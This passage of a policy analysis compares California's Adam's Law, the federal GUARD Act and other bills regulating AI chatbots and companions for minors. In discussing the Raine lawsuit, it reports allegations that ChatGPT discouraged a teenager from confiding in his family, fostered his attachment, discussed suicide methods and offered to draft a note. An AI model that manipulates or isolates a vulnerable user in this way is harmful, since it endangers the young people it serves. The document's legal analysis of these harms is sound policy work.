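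A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for actual damages, legal fees and a court order. This private right of action covers the crisis protocol, usage safeguards, default settings, notices that the chatbot is AI, and the list of prohibited conduct, which includes unlawful advertising during a chat. It does not cover failures in age assurance, risk assessment or record-keeping. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Unlike SB 243, the law guarantees no minimum sum to a plaintiff who wins.

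### What changed after June

The bill was stricter in June 2026 than when Newsom signed it. CalMatters' version history (2026) shows major amendments on 17 and 28 August.

| Subject | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Warning parents | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | In an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a linked parent or offer direct access to a crisis line |
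| Harmful conduct | Take measures that prevent it | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Memory | Delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications | None overnight or during school hours | None at any time by default |
| Families' lawsuits | Any violation that causes actual harm; actual and punitive damages | Selected duties only; actual damages |
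| Audits | Every year, with the full report sent to the attorney general | First by 2029, then every two years, with a summary sent |
| Smaller companies | No exemption from audits | Exempt from audits until 2032 if revenue is below $500 million |

The 17 August version also added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Eleven days later, legislators removed that duty, punitive damages for families and the 12-hour deadline. The same amendments named the bill Adam's Law. The enacted text still lets courts grant "any other relief" they consider proper, but a family would struggle to obtain punitive damages because legislators had deleted them from the bill.

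Some changes favoured children by broadening the ban on notifications and replacing a prohibition on "excessively sycophantic" replies with a list of specific conduct, including simulated romance. But families lost the most in the final amendments, which weakened both the remedies and the duties that matter in a crisis.

OpenAI's role in these changes is unclear. Sam Altman tried to speak with Newsom in the week before the vote, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly that week.

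On 28 August, the day of the final amendments, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. It listed age determination, audits and parental tools among the key provisions it supported, but not families' right to sue. In the company's public endorsement three days later, O'Leary (2026) welcomed the bill's treatment of memory, which she said helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise concerning patterns. The Raines' complaint, by contrast, alleges that memory deepened Adam's attachment to ChatGPT.

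OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before the letter. The company automatically places users in this protected version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI had therefore already begun to provide much of what the law requires, although the law's strict time limits go further than the break reminders and quiet hours that the company described.

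### A gap in the first half of 2027

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors. It sets no delayed date for that deletion, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new protections for children begin six months later.

During those months, neither law will require the disclosures, break reminders or limits on sexual content that SB 243 required for users known to be minors. SB 243's duties towards users of all ages, including the crisis protocol, will remain in force. The new section on age assurance is not delayed, so operators will apparently have to determine users' ages in January but will not have to treat children differently until July.

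This looks like a drafting mistake. TechNet had complained that the bill duplicated SB 243, and legislators responded by removing the overlapping duties without matching the dates. Large companies are unlikely to withdraw safeguards for half a year, but small developers would have more freedom to do so than they had in 2026.

### Objections and replies

TechNet argued that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it worked. It also said fixed time limits did not suit a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for schoolwork, and that each company's risk assessment should determine such settings. Under the enacted law, a parent can raise the limits, but this does not help a student whose parents never link an account.

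The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said audits under European law were expensive and never-ending. Startups, represented by the American Innovators Network, feared they would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The longer audit cycle and the revenue exemption largely address the startups' complaint about audits, though startups must still carry out risk assessments.

The network also warned that a ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague and might violate the First Amendment. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied, citing the law professor Cass Sunstein, that AI has no speech rights of its own, so restricting it raises a constitutional problem only where this affects people's rights. They acknowledged that children have a right to receive information and that courts have only begun to consider whether this includes a chatbot's output.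 Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee, so its analysis is not neutral. The Florida case in which a judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defence has since settled, which leaves little precedent. The enacted ban on flattery "disproportionate to the context" is still vague, and a court might find it harder to uphold than the ban on simulating romance with a child.

The bill's authors stress that the device signal does not identify anyone. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy wanted the bill's protections to cover all users, which would have reduced the need to determine users' ages. The law also creates a conflict between safety and teenagers' privacy from their parents. Legislators addressed this by making an exception for notices that would put the child at risk of serious harm.

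Other groups wanted a tougher law. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective asked for provisions from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate friendship with children. The enacted law doesn't go that far, and the final amendments deleted a ban on chatbots expressing emotional attachment to a child. Wicks replied that the bill's authors had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". Adam's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

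Nobody appears to have challenged Adam's Law in court by early December 2026. Companies may have little reason to hurry, since most of its duties do not begin until July.

### How the law would apply to the Raines' allegations

The Raines' lawsuit concerns events in 2024 and 2025, so Adam's Law does not govern it. If the law had been in force then, its default limits would have cut Adam's use from the alleged nearly four hours a day to two, unless his parents had raised the limits. Because he was 16, OpenAI could probably have left ChatGPT's memory on, but only with guardrails against the kind of reinforcement the complaint describes.

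The list of prohibited conduct closely matches the Raines' allegations. They say that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family, claimed to understand him better than his brother did, and helped him plan his death. They could argue that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable measures against each of these. As under AB 1064, they would still have to prove causation. It is also unclear how parents can use the law's private right of action after a child has died, since the law refers to a parent acting on the child's behalf.

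The crisis protocol might not have led OpenAI to warn Adam's parents. The company would have had to determine that a threat was credible and imminent, and its software allegedly scored Adam's last image at zero for self-harm risk. The hundreds of messages flagged earlier could be used to argue that OpenAI should have recognised the danger, but legislators removed the words "should know" from this provision in the final amendments. Even if OpenAI had recognised an imminent threat, it could have offered Adam a direct connection to a crisis line without telling his parents.

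## The GUARD Act: a federal ban on AI companions for minors

The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 in the United States from using AI companions, a step that California's legislators did not take in Adam's Law. The Senate bill, S. 3062, is formally called the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

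### From introduction to the Senate calendar

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 28 October 2025, six weeks after he chaired the hearing at which Matthew Raine testified. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was a leading cosponsor. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended the press conference, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office. By spring 2026 the bill had 19 cosponsors, from conservatives such as Mike Lee of Utah to liberals such as Peter Welch of Vermont.

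On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text with a narrower version and approved it unanimously, with bereaved parents again attending, as Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Some news coverage still described the old text. K-12 Dive, for example, wrote that everyone who used a chatbot would have to verify their age, which the new version no longer required.

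The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, sent the new version to the full Senate on 11 May. It became number 406 on the Senate's calendar of bills ready for debate and has apparently not moved since. In late September the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the November midterms concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Hawley has been trying to pass other bills in the final weeks of the session. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that he and Dick Durbin had got a measure into a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill. The measure would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms. Mollenkamp mentions no similar plan for the GUARD Act.

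The bill expires if the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing it. A senator would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would normally go back to committee. The unanimous vote would help politically but would have no legal effect in the new Congress. Even if the Senate passed the bill in December, the House would have to approve the same text before the session ended.

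### What the introduced bill required

The October version, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), regulated nearly all AI chatbots and set stricter rules for AI companions. It defined an AI chatbot as any service or software that accepts open-ended input and gives adaptive responses that its developer has not fully determined in advance. It exempted tools that give only limited, contextual replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. It defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives humanlike responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication.

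Age verification applied to every chatbot, including those that were not companions. Companies would have had to:

- require each user to have an account;
- freeze all existing accounts on the day the law took effect, and restore each one only after verifying the user's age;
- verify the age of every new user, and recheck all users periodically.

The GUARD Act would have let companies verify a user's age with a government identity document or any other commercially reasonable method that reliably identified adults, but not with a birth date typed in by the user. A company that determined a user was a minor would have had to block that user from its AI companions, but could have allowed them to use its other chatbots.

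At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, every chatbot would also have had to disclose that it was not human. It would also have had to state, then and at regular intervals, that it did not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and it would have been barred from claiming to be a licensed professional.

The bill created two federal crimes. One covered chatbots that pose a risk of soliciting minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct or to produce sexual images. The other covered chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. For either crime, prosecutors would have had to prove that the company knew this about its chatbot or showed "reckless disregard", which generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Hawley's office said the crimes applied to companies that act "knowingly", but recklessness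 would have been enough. The penalty was a fine of up to $100,000 per offence, with no prison term.

The US Attorney General could also have sued companies that broke the rules on age verification, disclosures or companions, and sought up to $100,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could have sought only an injunction. Families had no right to sue under the bill, although the US Attorney General could have sought restitution.

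### What the committee changed

The official print, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), contains both versions.

| Provision | Introduced in October 2025 | Reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone who owns, operates or offers a chatbot to people in the US | Anyone who offers a chatbot publicly to consumers |
| AI companion | Designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of several listed ways |
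| Accounts and age verification | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also bank, device or app store records that rest on verified ID, or another reasonable method |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | Start of each conversation |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors in sexual content or supplies it to them |
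| Crime concerning self-harm and violence | Chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces; victims of any age | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Who can commit the crimes | Those who design, develop or offer the chatbot | Those who offer it publicly |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| US Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas and broad rulemaking | Limited rulemaking; no express subpoena power |

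The committee kept the ban on companions for minors, the disclaimers about professional services, the recklessness standard and the start date of 180 days after enactment. It added a ban on hiring age-checking firms with close ties to certain foreign adversaries, including China. It also added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

Both versions let a company use age information from a phone or computer, but the committee lists it only where it comes from verified identification. California's device signal relies on what a parent enters, so it might not qualify.

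### Which products would count as companions

The committee's definition has two alternatives. A chatbot is an AI companion if, in a way that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, it either:

- persistently expresses affection or attachment to the user, or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"; or
- has a persistent identity or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

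A character app such as Character.AI would be an AI companion under both versions, because its persistent characters simulate relationships with users. A character that only narrates an adventure game might fall outside the committee's definition, which requires an AI companion to simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction as well as have a persona.

ChatGPT, as the Raines describe it, is harder to classify. Under the October text, OpenAI could have argued that it designed ChatGPT for general tasks, though the Raines' allegations about memory and expressions of sympathy would have counted against this. The committee dropped the word "designed", so OpenAI's purpose would matter less than how ChatGPT behaves. Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about his despair for months and received sympathetic replies. These allegations closely fit the bill's wording on emotional disclosures, and a court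 could well find that ChatGPT was an AI companion.

The duty to verify age applies to everyone who uses an AI companion, so if ChatGPT as a whole counts as one, every adult who uses it for coding or recipes would have to prove their age. The committee's narrowing would then achieve little for the most popular chatbots. OpenAI might avoid this by offering a separate version that does not engage with users' emotions. But the bill contains no exception for supportive replies in a crisis, and a cautious company might make its chatbot curt with a distressed teenager to stay outside the definition. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence that exempts crisis referrals.

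A homework tutor would usually fall outside the ban. One that can discuss only algebra might not count as an AI chatbot under either version. A tutor that answers questions on any subject would count, and the October text would have required all its users to verify their ages. The committee's version would require only the disclosures, including a reminder in each conversation that the tutor does not practise law or medicine. But if the company gave the tutor a name and a personality and had it act as the student's friend, it could become an AI companion that no student under 18 may use.

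If the law had been in force and ChatGPT had counted as an AI companion, OpenAI would have had to refuse Adam an account in September 2024, when he wanted help with chemistry. That might have prevented everything his parents allege happened later. If ChatGPT had not counted as a companion, the committee's version would have given him little more than notices and disclaimers.

The self-harm offense could apply either way. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods and offered to draft a note, which fits the bill's original word "encourages" better than the committee's "solicits, induces, or coerces". The flagged messages could help prosecutors show recklessness, but the committee's wording makes the rest of the case harder to prove.

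### Surveillance, anonymity and free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the October bill "a sprawling surveillance and censorship regime". It argued that companies must collect identity documents, financial records or face scans to verify age, and that hackers have repeatedly stolen such data from the firms that process it. Periodic rechecks require companies to keep the data or collect it again. Verified users also lose their anonymity, which matters most to people such as abuse survivors, dissidents and undocumented immigrants. EFF added that only the largest companies could bear the cost and legal risk.

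Under both versions, companies may collect only the data they need, must encrypt it in transit and may not share or sell it. These rules reduce the risk of misuse but do not restore anonymity. The sponsors' public statements hardly address this loss of anonymity. In *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), another announcement from Hawley's office, Senator Tom Cotton said in general terms that children reach horrific content too easily and that companies must therefore use "proper age verification".

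EFF also warned that teenagers might lose access to homework help, customer service and search engines, an objection that applies mainly to the October text. In its later analysis, EFF acknowledged that the committee had addressed some of its broadest concerns, and turned to AI companions. It gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. It also pointed out that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. Under the committee's version, even adults would lose access to AI companions if they could not prove their age.

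Some of EFF's remaining criticisms are weaker. It feared that a customer service chatbot might count as an AI companion if it responded sympathetically to frustration, but the bill exempts chatbots confined to a narrow purpose. It also wrote that state officials would enforce the $250,000 penalties, but the bill lets states seek only injunctions. Still, the vague definition and a penalty of that size for each violation would give small developers a strong reason to exclude minors from anything that resembles a companion.

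Whether the GUARD Act is constitutional remains an open question. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. But in cases that do not involve obscenity, some courts have applied a much stricter test to limits on minors' access to online platforms and struck them down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The GUARD Act's criminal provision on sexual content is closer to the Texas law than its ban on companions is, because the ban covers much lawful conversation. The sponsors could defend the ban as a rule about product design. But its definition of a companion depends partly on what a chatbot expresses, such as affection, so a court might treat the ban as a restriction on speech.

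### Parents, benefits and the case for a ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objects to the ban itself. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, written after the committee vote, it argues that companions can give minors advice, emotional support and a low-pressure way to practise social skills. Neither version of the bill would let parents consent to their child's use, and the bill treats a 13-year-old like a 17-year-old. ITIF would prefer better parental controls and more information about what companions discuss with children.

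ITIF reports that Hawley maintains the bill does not ban children from chatbots. He is right about chatbots that are not companions, but if ChatGPT counts as a companion, the bill would ban teenagers from using it. On parental authority, Senator James Lankford said parents should not have to wonder whether a digital tool at home is manipulating their children. Blumenthal said companies had "betrayed any claim" to the public's trust, so he would not leave the design of safeguards to them.

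Both sides make claims about teenagers that go beyond the evidence they cite. ITIF writes that most young people treat AI companions as tools and do not confuse them with friends. Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Common Sense Media reported a similar figure for teenagers who had ever used an AI companion, which does not show that they preferred it to friends.

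The families argue for a ban on the grounds that milder measures, such as disclosures, hotline messages and parental controls, are too weak. Parental controls help only if parents know their children use AI, and Common Sense Media had found that most did not know. This argument is a strong reply to ITIF's proposal, since a parent who is unaware of a companion cannot adjust its settings. It is weaker against a rule requiring a parent's consent before a minor can open an account, because the company would have to contact the parent first.

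### Rival bills in Congress

On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, by 267 votes to 117. Its chatbot provisions, the SAFE BOTs Act, are much milder than the GUARD Act. Providers would have to disclose that a chatbot is AI to users they know or should know are minors, and offer crisis hotline details when someone raises suicide, as the Congressional Research Service explains. They would also need reasonable policies on subjects such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law. Blumenthal and Senator Maria Cantwell opposed the package because it left out a duty for platforms to design products with care for children, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

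The Senate Commerce Committee advanced its own bills on 5 August. The CHATBOT Act, from the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and colleagues in both parties, would let teenagers use chatbots with a parent's consent, through family accounts with protective default settings. If a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, the company would have to refer them to crisis resources and notify a parent with a linked account, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. If the Raines had linked their account to Adam's, this rule would have required the company to warn them, which neither the GUARD Act nor Adam's Law guarantees. EFF opposes this bill too, as Mullin (2026) explains in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

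The committee also advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long chatbots retain what minors tell them. Senators removed the bill's private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The two bills absorbed much of the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff had introduced in June. According to Curtis's office, the provisions that moved into the CHATBOT Act include a ban on materially helping a minor to plan or attempt suicide.

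### State laws and federal pre-emption

States have moved faster than Congress. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), an ITIF report that warns of a patchwork of conflicting rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to shape state bills so that some of their main products are exempt.

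New York's S 9051, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) prohibits 12 "unsafe AI companion features" rather than banning companions for minors outright. The features include flattery, claims to have human emotions, encouragement of secrecy and content that promotes or facilitates suicide. A chatbot may not use personal matters that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This rule would have restricted ChatGPT's memory of Adam's conversations.

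The New York law covers almost any conversational AI system, clearly including ChatGPT. Operators must use age assurance before offering the prohibited features to anyone, but at least one of their methods must either require no government ID or keep the user anonymous to them. This addresses part of EFF's objection to the GUARD Act. The state attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation, but the law gives families no new right to sue. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the prohibited categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

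The GUARD Act would leave in force any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the Act itself. The bill does not expressly override weaker laws, though companies might argue that Adam's Law and New York's law are less protective because they let minors use companions. A company could obey both the federal and state rules by keeping minors off its companions. The state laws would then matter most for chatbots outside the federal definition.

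The KIDS Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and it expressly preserves stronger protections for minors and product liability claims like the Raines'. But a coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger state rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act mentions no override of state laws.

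Broader AI proposals pose a greater threat to state chatbot laws. A House proposal in June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The same month, the White House offered to support child safety bills in exchange for a block on state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). A Senate draft would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether any of these measures would displace Adam's Law or New York's law depends on the exceptions Congress writes into it, and a promise to protect children will likely be among the hardest points to negotiate.
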